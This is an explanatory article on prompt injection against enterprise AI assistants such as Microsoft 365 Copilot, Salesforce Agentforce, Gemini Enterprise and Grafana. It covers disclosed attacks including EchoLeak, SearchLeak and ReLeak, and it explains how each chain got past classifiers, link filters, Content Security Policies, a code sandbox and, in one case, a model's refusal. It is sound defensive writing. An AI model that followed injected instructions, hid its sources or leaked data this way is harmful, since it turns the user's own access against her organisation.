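# Prompt injection in enterprise AI assistants: how attackers reach tools, data and credentials, and how to limit the damage

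## How an AI assistant reads company data, and why text can command it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model, an AI system that produces text by continuing the text it receives. The attacker supplies text that makes the model act against the wishes of its developer or user. In a plain chatbot, the damage is mostly limited to a wrong or embarrassing answer. But companies now connect language models to their mail, documents and business systems, so the same attack can make a model send a message, hand over a contract or place an order. A language model connected in this way is called an assistant, or an agent when it chooses and carries out several steps by itself.

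In this invented example, a manufacturer gives its purchasing department an assistant that can read supplier emails, search the archive of signed contracts, draft and send replies, and create purchase orders in the ordering system. A buyer types a request into a chat window, and the assistant works on it in her name.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the buyer asks the assistant to read this morning's email from the bracket supplier, check the prices in it against the contract, and reply.

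The developer had already written instructions covering what the assistant is for, what tone to take, which tools it has and what information each tool needs. The application puts those instructions in front of the user's request and passes both to the model. All the text the model gets at one time is its context, which is short at this point.

The model's first output is a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out. It contains the name of a tool (here the one that reads mail) and some arguments (the supplier's name, today's date). The application recognises the tool call, stops the model, queries the mail server and adds the supplier's email, word for word, to the end of the context. The model then runs again on the longer text and produces a second tool call, this time to search the contract archive. This step, called retrieval, searches company data and puts the matching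 passages into the context. A third run produces the reply and a tool call to send it.

Products differ in when they retrieve company data. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, PowerPoint and other office programs, does so before the model runs. In this step, which Microsoft calls grounding, Copilot looks up material related to the user's prompt through Microsoft Graph (the interface to an organisation's mail, chats and files) and adds it to the prompt. Whatever the order, passages that the employee may never have read end up in the model's context next to her own words.

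He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, a paper that proposes a defence for agents, write the loop in a compact form. At step *t* the context is

Hₜ = (T, A₁ … Aₜ₋₁, O₁ … Oₜ₋₁)

where T is the user's task, the A's are the model's earlier outputs and the O's are the results that came back from tool calls. The model then draws its next output from a probability distribution that depends on all of it:

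Aₜ ~ π( · | Hₜ)

Software runs any tool calls in Aₜ and appends the results, and the loop repeats until an output contains no tool call. Every earlier O appears on the right-hand side, so the supplier's email from step 1 can influence the archive search at step 2 and the outgoing reply at step 3. Anyone who can write one O can affect everything after it, without access to the model, the developer's instructions or the buyer's screen.

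### Why the model has no separate channel for orders

The developer's instructions, the buyer's request and the supplier's email all reach the model through the same channel. Software first converts them into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number, and joins these into a single sequence. *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, explains that a chat with named speakers is still just a sequence of tokens, with a few extra tokens to mark where each speaker begins.

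OpenAI has published the format for its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, so the sequence of tokens they read is open to inspection. Each message consists of an opening marker (token number 200006), the name of a role, a second marker, the content and a closing marker. In OpenAI's worked example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. A single string contains the general settings, the developer's instructions with the definitions of the weather tools, the user's question, the model's reasoning, its tool call and the returned temperature of 20 degrees, one after another. The string ends with the marker that opens the assistant's next message, and the model continues from there.

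When instructions conflict, OpenAI wants the model to put system settings first, followed by the developer, the user, the model's own earlier output and, last, tool results. A supplier's email arrives as a tool result, so it shouldn't override instructions from any other role. But the model learned this ranking in training, which doesn't guarantee that it will follow it. An operating system can stop a program from reading a file, whereas a role marker only makes some outputs more likely than others. The email's text still affects the output, as it must for the assistant to use it.

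Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how strongly wording affects the role a model assigns to text. They built classifiers that estimate the role of each token from the model's internal activations. They trained the classifiers on ordinary web text, wrapping each passage in the markers of every role in turn so that only the markers differed. They then relabelled the user messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. If the markers determined the model's internal state, the classifiers should have identified the text as tool output nearly every time. Instead, across four models, they gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88 percent and "tool" never more than 20 percent. Wording outweighed the label, which is a security problem because the provider controls the label but the attacker controls the wording.

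This confusion affects what an agent does. In 1,000 attempts, Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise a web page containing a hidden order to upload a secret file. They varied only the text around the order. The agent uploaded the file in 2 percent of attempts where the measured confusion was lowest and in 70 percent where it was highest.

Figures like these are attack success rates, meaning the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker's goal is reached. A rate is hard to interpret unless readers know which of the two it measures and what counts as reaching the goal. For example, He and colleagues check whether the record of the run contains the tool calls the attacker wanted and, where feasible, also inspect the final state of the system. A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high overall risk. If an attacker sends a hundred emails and each has an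 independent 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. A hundred near-copies of one email aren't independent, so the chance for an attacker who sends those is probably lower. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better.

Training and role markers still have some value. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues found that ordinary injections succeeded in 0 to 2 percent of attempts against most of the models, but in 26 percent against the smaller gpt-oss model. A stronger attack they designed raised the rate to between 56 and 70 percent on every model in that test. A model that resists familiar attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to an unfamiliar one. The internal measurements cover only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the same percentages may not hold for the largest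 commercial systems.

The further a token was from the start of the context, the less system-level status the classifiers detected, and inserting extra system markers did not change this. Developers commonly respond to injection by adding more warnings to their instructions, but those warnings may lose authority as the list grows.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection got its name in September 2022. The researcher Riley Goodside had just posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, was told to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an order to write something else, and GPT-3 followed that order even when its instructions warned at length that the passage might contain tricks. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security flaw because developers were already building products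 by joining their instructions and other people's text into one string. Within days, members of the public were making a recruitment company's Twitter bot say whatever they liked.

Those were cases of direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the hostile text into the assistant's input. This limits the risk to a company, because the attacker must be able to use the assistant.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts hostile text in content that the model reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a file. The attacker doesn't need an account. The researchers built mock assistants on GPT-4 with tools for email, an address book, web search and memory. In one demonstration, an incoming email caused the assistant to read the address book and send the same hostile text to the contacts,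 much as a computer worm spreads. They also tested a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, by hiding text in a page that was open in the browser. The text set a goal but left the model to generate the persuasion. Bing Chat persuaded the visitor to give his real name, then offered him a link that contained it.

These demonstrations on early systems showed that this route was possible, but not how often such attacks succeed. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot later used the same route, by email.

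An indirect attack on the procurement assistant might start with a supplier's email containing a paragraph addressed to the assistant, perhaps in white type on a white background. The email is untrusted content, meaning text that someone without authority over the assistant could have written or altered. When the buyer asks for a routine check against the contract, the assistant also searches the archive for a competitor's prices and includes them in the reply. Moving data out of the company to a place the attacker controls is called exfiltration. This would be a zero-click attack, because the buyer did nothing beyond ordinary use.

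He et al. distinguish attacks that require an extra tool call from attacks that corrupt a call the user wanted anyway. If the buyer asks only for a summary and the assistant creates a purchase order, the order itself is unexpected. If she asks for a purchase order and hostile text changes the quantity, the list of tool calls looks normal. Removing the ordering tool during a summary would stop the first attack, but it can't stop the second, because the assistant needs that tool to do what she asked.

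The distinction between direct and indirect prompt injection is not always clear. Greshake and colleagues mention users who copy text containing a hidden instruction from an attacker's website and paste it into a chatbot. The instruction then arrives in the user's own message, although an outsider wrote it.

Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, but people often use the terms as synonyms, which causes confusion when companies compare products. Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce material that its maker's rules forbid, often by setting up a fictional scene in which the rules don't apply. The attacker is normally the person typing. An injected order to forward a contract may involve no forbidden material, since forwarding documents is part of the assistant's job. The two can overlap. Ye and colleagues treat a jailbreak as prompt injection only if the text impersonates a source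 with more authority, and Greshake and colleagues delivered jailbreak text through a web page. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed such text, but followed it when it came from the page. A company therefore can't use a vendor's figures on jailbreak resistance to predict how the product will handle a hostile email.

### Whose permissions the assistant uses

To read a mailbox or an archive, an assistant needs an access token, a digital credential that allows software to act in a service within stated permissions. Access tokens are unrelated to the tokens that make up text. According to Microsoft's *Get access on behalf of a user*, an application needs an access token before it can call Microsoft Graph, and the token indicates whether the application acts for a signed-in user or under its own identity.

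Microsoft gives the example of an application with permission to read all files. Under delegated access, where the application acts for a signed-in user, it can read only the files that user could open. Under app-only access, with no user present, it can read every file in the organisation's part of the Microsoft cloud. Assistants for employees usually use delegated access. Microsoft says that Copilot can reach only data the user is authorised to see, and Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes a similar arrangement for agents that act for signed-in users.

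Delegation is a good way to stop a curious employee from using the assistant to read the board's salaries, but it doesn't help much against an outsider's email. When the procurement assistant requests a competitor's contract, the archive checks whether the buyer may read that contract and, because she may, returns it. Her access token identifies her and the application, but it has no field for the text that prompted the request. Although the supplier has no account in the archive, the assistant uses the buyer's account to follow the instructions in his email.

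Computer security has for decades used the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler could also update the system's billing file, which ordinary users couldn't touch. In the version in UT Austin's lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, a user names the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system allows this because the compiler has permission to write there, and the billing records are lost.

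Hardy's compiler had two sources of authority, the user's and its own, and a programmer could decide which should apply to which file. The procurement assistant acts with the buyer's authority, but the person who wants to misuse it is a third party whose text sits in the same context as the buyer's. To apply the right authority, the system would need to know whose instructions led to each tool call, and the model's output doesn't reliably show that.

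### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. A carelessly written program pastes a visitor's input, such as a username, into the middle of an SQL command. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by another command, the quotation mark can end the username early and the database then runs the visitor's command, which can delete a whole table.

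The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the username separately. The database interprets the command before it handles the username, so nothing in the username can become part of the command. Developers don't need to recognise attacks to block them.

Willison at first hoped for something similar, with one input for instructions and another for data. One version of GPT-3 already had two such inputs, and injections in the data input still worked. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he had concluded that the two-input solution was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the existing design of language models.

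In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, warned that security specialists who treat the two as the same problem will choose the wrong protections. He argues that a database engine already distinguishes between commands it executes and data it stores or looks up, and a parameterised query enforces that distinction. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. If a job candidate hides an order to approve the application in a CV, a model that scores CVs may carry it out, because it processes the CV and the scoring instructions in the same way. Developers can train a model to favour instructions or mark which passages are data, but both methods try to add a distinction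 that the technology doesn't have. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

That conclusion is partly a forecast, and David C hedges it. The premise about current models looks solid, and measurements by Ye and colleagues support it in a different way. Ye's team is more open about the future, though, and lists clean internal separation of roles as a research problem rather than an impossibility.

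Even if a model kept perfect track of who wrote what, it would face a difficulty that databases don't, because outside text can legitimately influence what an assistant does. A username should never affect which command a database runs, but if a supplier's email asks for confirmation of a delivery date, the buyer probably wants the assistant to confirm it. He and colleagues give the extreme case of a user who tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. The attacker only has to add an item, and the researchers exclude such cases from what their defence tries to stop. Most office work is less extreme, and outside text should influence only part of the action.

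David C therefore prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and to focus on limiting what it can do when confused. Ordinary software around the model can still block an action, whatever the model outputs. He also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases but few had protected themselves, and it took a decade of breaches to make safe habits the default.

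He suggests judging an assistant by the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to its tools. For the procurement assistant, that means a supplier could read every contract the buyer can read, write to anyone from her address, and place orders in the company's name. He writes that if a company can't tolerate the risk that remains after it adds protections, the task may not suit a language model.

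## How one email could steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee a single email. The employee didn't have to open it or click on anything. The researchers named the attack EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. According to techwormom.pages.dev, a minor news site, Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and fixed it in May 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

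Microsoft already had several controls against such an attack, and each failed for a different reason. The head of the research team gives the fullest account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025).

### How the email reached the model

Anyone who knows an employee's email address can put text in her mailbox, which Copilot searches along with her files, Teams chats and the company's SharePoint sites (internal web pages and document stores). This gives outsiders a way to send Copilot instructions, even though only employees can open it. The attack worked from any sender's address, and as far as Ravia's team knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented it.

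The next control was a classifier, a program trained to spot injected instructions before they reach the model. Microsoft calls such injections cross-prompt injection attacks, or XPIA. The researchers got past the classifier by addressing the instructions to the email's recipient and not mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot. Colleagues and suppliers often send each other instructions, so the email looked like ordinary correspondence, but the model still followed the instructions. Ravia thinks detecting such emails is inherently difficult, though not quite impossible, and he partly blames a shortage of realistic examples for training classifiers.

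An email that passes the classifier has no effect until Copilot retrieves it, and Copilot retrieves only what seems relevant to the employee's question. Relevance ranking is meant to improve answers, but it also makes the attack harder because the attacker can't see what employees ask.

Ravia explains the problem by assuming that Copilot uses a common kind of search, which may or may not be the case. In this kind of search, software converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way and picks the passages closest to it. A usual measure of closeness between two embeddings *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity:

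cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and lower values mean the passages have less in common. An email about one topic has one embedding, so Copilot will retrieve it only for questions near that topic.

The researchers got around this with RAG spraying. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer with the help of retrieved passages. The attacker spreads hostile text over many topics so that some piece of it will be close to almost any question. He can send many emails or, as Aim Labs did, one long email that the search software will cut into chunks, each with its own embedding.

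The researchers first considered repeating the same text with random characters added or swapped. In a test with one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, lower than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". They expected a language model to understand the altered copies, but they didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so they couldn't work out which alterations would spread the copies well. Instead, they used a simpler method and made the email look like a collection of staff guides, with one heading for onboarding, another for leave of absence and so on, and the same instructions under each. An employee's question to Copilot about her leave could then bring the attacker's email into the context.

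Ravia says this was enough for Copilot to retrieve the email in response to questions on various topics, but he gives no success rate. EchoLeak therefore showed that the attack was possible, but not how often one email would have worked in normal use.

Copilot also normally names the sources behind an answer, and seeing the email listed might have made the employee suspicious. But an instruction in the email said that its "recipient" must never mention the email, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the sources.

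### Choosing what to steal

Once in the context, the email instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive information there. This information could come from earlier messages in the chat, documents Copilot had just retrieved, or details that Microsoft loads into every conversation, such as the names of the user and her organisation.

The control at this stage was the employee's own permissions, which didn't stop the attacker from stealing data she was allowed to see. How much the attacker could steal depended on what was in Copilot's context. An employee who had spent the morning discussing an acquisition with Copilot could have lost a good deal, while a new chat about her leave might have contained little worth stealing.

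Ravia calls this step an LLM (large language model) scope violation. Text from outside the company makes the model use the company's internal information without the user's consent. This is another case of the confused deputy.

Ravia wants a new term for a practical reason. "Buffer overflow" is a broad name for several kinds of memory error, and he argues that programmers needed the narrower term "stack overflow" to develop a protection specific to that kind. He thinks a defence could similarly look for outside text that would make the assistant access internal data, rather than for any text that resembles an injection.

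That would be a clearer target, but answering plenty of legitimate email from suppliers also requires internal information. Ravia's definition distinguishes the two by the user's explicit consent, which software would have to infer from a request as loose as "deal with this morning's email". Ravia recommends guardrails that Aim Labs developed against scope violations, but gives no test results for them.

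### Getting the data out

Copilot could reach only the organisation's own resources, so the model couldn't send the data directly to the attacker. The researchers used the chat window instead. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation that the web page turns into headings, links and images. A link can carry data because the server that receives a request can record the whole address. If Copilot writes a link to the attacker's server with a password in the address, the attacker receives the password when the user clicks the link.

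Microsoft had anticipated this, and Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers. But the filter missed reference-style Markdown links, which list the address separately from the text the reader sees. The researchers' first working attack used one of these links and still needed the employee to click it.

Images removed the need for a click, because a browser loads an image as soon as it appears on the page. The filter had the same gap for images as for links, but at this point the browser stopped the attack.

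It did so because of a Content Security Policy, a list that a website sends with its pages to tell the browser which sources it may load each kind of content from. The browser refuses to load that content from anywhere else. The attacker's server wasn't on Copilot's list of image sources, so the browser sent no request and no data left. This policy was already in place before EchoLeak, although some press accounts say Microsoft introduced it afterward. Ravia reproduces the list in full.

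The list had 29 distinct entries, mostly Microsoft's own services. The researchers went through them looking for a service that would fetch another address on request. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. Then they found one in Teams that had no such condition, which completed the attack:

1. Copilot's answer contains an image with an address at Teams. Inside that address is a second one, which points to the attacker's server and includes the stolen data.
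2. The browser finds Teams on the list of permitted sources and sends the request.
3. A Teams server reads the second address and contacts the attacker's server.
4. The attacker finds the data in his server's log.

A Content Security Policy controls what the browser does, but it has no control over what a Microsoft server does after the browser contacts it. If a permitted site will fetch any address it receives, permitting that site creates much the same risk of leaking data as permitting the whole internet.

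Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first practical attack of its kind on an application built on a language model. Willison (2025), who was not promoting a guardrail, described it in a short blog post as an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". Both descriptions are reasonable, because hiding stolen data in the address of a link or image was already a known technique, but doing it without a click, through an ordinary email and past several layers of defence in a major office product, was new.

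Aim Labs knew of no affected customers. Microsoft said attackers had not gained access to sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

### SearchLeak: a link that typed the prompt

In June 2026, another security company, Varonis, disclosed an attack called SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824). It is a separate flaw from EchoLeak, though some accounts confuse the two, and it required the employee to click on a link. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how Varonis combined three weaknesses.

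The link opened the enterprise search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The page's address can include search terms, and Varonis put instructions there instead. Copilot carried them out as soon as the page opened. Phishing tools were unlikely to flag the link because it led to a real Microsoft page. The model's training to rank users above retrieved content wouldn't have helped either, because the attacker's instructions arrived as the user's own request.

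Varonis had used the same method a few months earlier in Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot. At the time, The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) told readers that the attack didn't affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot. Taler writes that his team was surprised when the method worked there too. (Varonis later described another attack that started from such a link, CoSnitch, also against Copilot.)

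The instructions told Copilot to search the employee's mailbox, take the title of an email and put it in the address of an image. Unlike in EchoLeak, the attacker could tell Copilot what to look for instead of depending on what was already in the context. In Varonis's demonstration, the title contained a security code of the kind websites send to confirm a login.

The browser requested the image before Microsoft's output filter could make it harmless. The filter wrapped Copilot's answer in a code block so that the browser would display any HTML (the language of web pages) as plain text, but it did this only after Copilot had finished writing. Copilot's answers appear on the screen bit by bit, and the browser treated the unfinished answer as part of the page and requested the image. Programmers call this a race condition, meaning that the result depends on which of two processes finishes first.

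The Content Security Policy then failed in the same way as in EchoLeak, with Bing in place of Teams. Bing was on the list of permitted sources that Ravia had published a year before. Its image search lets people enter a picture's web address, and Bing's servers then fetch the picture.

Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, its highest severity level. Hardwareluxx's *Microsoft 365* dates the fix to early June, and SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails* dates it to the Tuesday before Varonis went public. Customers did not have to install or change anything, according to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*. Taler does not say when Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft and mentions no real victims.

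### ReLeak: three more ways out

Cato Networks, another security company, bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team that found EchoLeak became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, the team disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, called ReLeak, in a report of the same name (Simonovich, 2026).

In all three attacks, as in EchoLeak, an employee received an email, Copilot retrieved it while handling an ordinary request, and the model followed the instructions in it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Microsoft's injection defences failed to stop any of them. As in EchoLeak, the instructions resembled legitimate requests, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. The attacks differed in how they sent the data out.

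In one of them, CVE-2026-124115, Copilot put confidential information into the address of an image. When the browser loaded the image, Bing passed the information to the attacker's server. SearchLeak used a similar route but needed a click, according to the Russian news report *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026).

Another vulnerability, CVE-2026-124132, involved documents that Copilot creates and saves to the company's cloud storage. The researchers got Copilot to add a link whose address contained confidential data. When Microsoft's servers processed the new file in the background, they contacted that address. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. In their tests, the servers sent the data one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. A Content Security Policy couldn't have prevented this, because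 the employee's browser took no part in the transfer. Watching the chat window for suspicious images wouldn't have revealed the attack either.

The third attack, CVE-2026-78501, used Copilot's code interpreter, which lets the model write Python programs and run them in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from everything else. According to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox, but the researchers got round the restrictions and had a program send the data straight to an outside server. The flaw's severity score later rose from 7.4 to 8.6. Another company, Rubrik, had also escaped from Copilot's sandbox in an attack called ChatMate, which Microsoft fixed in April 2026, according to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*.

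Companies can also give the code interpreter to agents they build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio. Antipov says nobody has confirmed whether the flaws extended to those products. Cato also did not show all three attacks running together, although an attacker could in principle have switched to another way of getting data out when one failed.

Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft closed the sandbox exit on 17 September, the file exit on 11 November and the Bing exit on 15 November. The Bing exit stayed open for 87 to 109 days after Microsoft learned of it. Microsoft made the repairs on its own servers, and its advisory listed no action for customers to take (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*).

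Cato said it knew of no affected customers or real attacks, but this is only partly reassuring because outside researchers can't see what happens in most companies' Copilot accounts. Microsoft made a similar statement about EchoLeak. It was better placed to check because it runs the service, but it also had a reason to want that answer.

### Whether Microsoft has made too little progress

The ReLeak researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells security products for AI applications and agents, and customers who trust Microsoft's built-in protection have less reason to buy them. Microsoft patched the flaws behind all three attacks, which supports Cato's account of them, but Cato's view of Microsoft's progress is an opinion and needs other support.

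Separate research by Håkon Måløy, reported in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026), provides some support. Måløy hid instructions in a Word document. When Copilot used the document as a source for a new report, it halved every financial figure and copied the instructions into the report in small white type. A colleague who later used that report as a source would have passed the problem on. This attack was less dangerous than EchoLeak in that it didn't steal data and required someone to ask Copilot to draft or edit a document.

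On 31 March 2026, Microsoft confirmed the behaviour Måløy had reported. It blocked the wording he had used and later moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. Måløy changed the wording, and the attack worked the next day on GPT-5.6, an even newer model. On 28 July, 144 days after his report, he could still reproduce attacks of this type. EchoLeak had worked on a Copilot that ran on GPT-4, so several generations of better models had not fixed the underlying weakness.

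It would be a bit unfair to fault Microsoft for not solving prompt injection, which no other company has solved and which may have no solution. The article on SoylentNews describes the failure to separate users' instructions from other people's text as a problem for the whole industry, and David C of the NCSC doubts that a complete fix is possible. Microsoft claims only that its classifiers help to block high-risk prompts, and says they may not be available in every Copilot scenario, The Hacker News reports.

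The exits are a fairer test, because they are ordinary software and Microsoft controls all of them. Microsoft closed every exit that the researchers reported, and no public evidence shows that an attacker used one first, but it seems to have closed them one at a time. EchoLeak showed in 2025 that an attacker can get around the Content Security Policy through a permitted site that fetches other addresses. Bing was on the published list of permitted sites, and it served as the exit for SearchLeak in June 2026 and again for ReLeak that summer. Meanwhile, Copilot's new abilities to create files and run code had added new exits.

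For ReLeak, Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test prompts, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. This could support either side. The researchers may have needed the agents because Microsoft's defences had become harder to beat, or the agents may just have made searching easier. Without figures for the failed attempts, it's hard to tell which.

The verdict looks right about injection, and that part also applies to Microsoft's competitors, but it looks somewhat too harsh about the routes by which data can leave. In the table below, a link in the chain counts as remaining if a later attack used it or, for ReLeak, if Cato says it still works.

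| Case | Reported to Microsoft | Fixed | How the attacker's text got in | What Microsoft closed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | January 2025 | May 2025 | Email, no click | The reported chain, which ended in an image relayed by Teams | Emails could still direct Copilot; Bing could still relay data |
| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | Not stated | Early June 2026 | Link, one click | The reported chain, from the prompt in the link to the relay through Bing | Another route through Bing, which ReLeak used without a click |
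| ReLeak, code sandbox (CVE-2026-78501) | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | Email, no click | Direct network access from the sandbox | Emails could still direct Copilot; the file and Bing exits stayed open until November |
| ReLeak, generated files (CVE-2026-124132) | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | Email, no click | Background requests to links in new files | Emails could still direct Copilot; the Bing exit stayed open for four more days |
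| ReLeak, image through Bing (CVE-2026-124115) | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | Email, no click | The reported relay through Bing | Emails can still direct Copilot, according to Cato |

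## Listing where hostile text can enter and where data can leave

The attacks that stole data from Copilot all depended on three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gave this combination its name. An attacker can trick an assistant that has all three into sending them the data. If any one is missing, this kind of theft fails, even if the model follows every instruction the attacker plants.

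This means a company can judge much of its exposure without attacking anything, just from knowing what its assistant can read and do. The inventory consists of three lists:

1. every source the assistant reads, and who can write to it;
2. the private data it can read;
3. every way its output can cause a request to an outside server or a lasting change in another system.

The company has to make these lists itself, because each vendor may see only part of the combined system. Willison names 17 attacks of this kind on commercial products between April 2023 and June 2025, and says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. A vendor can't do that for a customer who connects one firm's mail tool to another firm's document tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to external tools and data, makes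 such combinations easy. Sometimes a single connection is enough to let hostile text in and private data out. An assistant using the official MCP server of GitHub, a site that hosts program code, could read problem reports that anyone can file on a public project, read private code, and publish proposed changes where an attacker could see them.

### Who can write to each source

An entry such as "customer records" is too broad for the first list, because a record that employees think of as internal may contain a stranger's text. For example, companies that use Salesforce's customer database can put a form called Web-to-Lead on their websites, and whatever a visitor types there becomes the record of a potential customer. Employees can then ask an AI agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform to process that record. Noma Security, which sells protection for AI systems, found that attackers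 could use the form to give the agent instructions, and reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. Noma called the flaw ForcedLeak, and The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity score as 9.4 out of 10.

*ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) is a security forum post that reproduces a report by Noma. Noma checked each field of the form and found that those for names, company and email address took 40 or 80 characters, too few for useful instructions, but the description field took 42,000. In the test, an employee made a routine request for the agent to look at the lead, answer the person's questions and draft an email with the results. The "questions" in the description were instructions to collect the email addresses of other leads and put them in an image URL.

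Salesforce's Content Security Policy should have stopped the browser from loading the image, but it still permitted a domain whose registration had lapsed. Noma bought the domain for $5 and received the data. The policy also permitted every address under amazonaws.com, where any Amazon customer can store files, so an attacker might not have needed the expired domain.

Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by 8 September Salesforce had recovered the domain and begun to enforce a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. Willison (2025), in *ForcedLeak*, explains that enforcing this list keeps the agent from producing links to untrusted domains. Both repairs address how data leaves, but strangers can still write in the form, which is designed to accept their input. Text they plant can go unnoticed until an employee asks about that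 lead, so Noma advised customers to search their existing leads for suspicious entries.

An inventory should record who can share documents and calendars, because an entry that says only "documents, written by employees" misses those planted by an attacker. Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of AI tools for companies, searches an organisation's mail, calendars and documents. Noma reported an attack on it, GeminiJack, in June 2025 and published it that December. The attacker put instructions in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email and waited for a routine search. Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* gives the example of an employee who asks to see the company's budgets. Gemini retrieved the planted document along with the real ones and followed its instructions. The attack could reach all the emails, calendars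 and documents that Gemini could search, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, and the data left in the address of an image. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that, as part of the fix, Google separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, a cloud product with the same weakness.

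Employees may never see the text that reaches the assistant this way. SafeBreach, another security company, noted that Google Calendar displays only the five most recent events. A sixth invitation stays hidden under "Show more", but Gemini still reads it, according to Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack*. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* described another attack, in which instructions in an invitation's description field exposed details of private meetings.

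Logs are easier to overlook, because people rarely think of them as text that outsiders can write. A web server records the address each visitor requests and the name the visitor's browser gives, and the visitor controls both. OffSeq's *Researchers Disclose Google Gemini AI Flaws Allowing Prompt Injection and Cloud Exploits* describes a flaw, since patched, that let attackers use the browser name to plant instructions for Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for people who run cloud systems.

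GrafanaGhost, which Noma disclosed in April 2026, also began with a log entry. Companies use Grafana to display data from many systems on one screen, so it often has access to financial figures, customer records and server status. CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace* describes how an attacker crafts a web address that ends up in the logs and carries hidden instructions to Grafana's AI assistant. The instructions direct the assistant to show an image from the attacker's server, with company data in the image's address. Grafana blocked outside images, but its check accepted as internal one form of address that the browser treated as external. The model refused the instructions until the researchers found a keyword that made it accept them. Grafana Labs corrected the image check.

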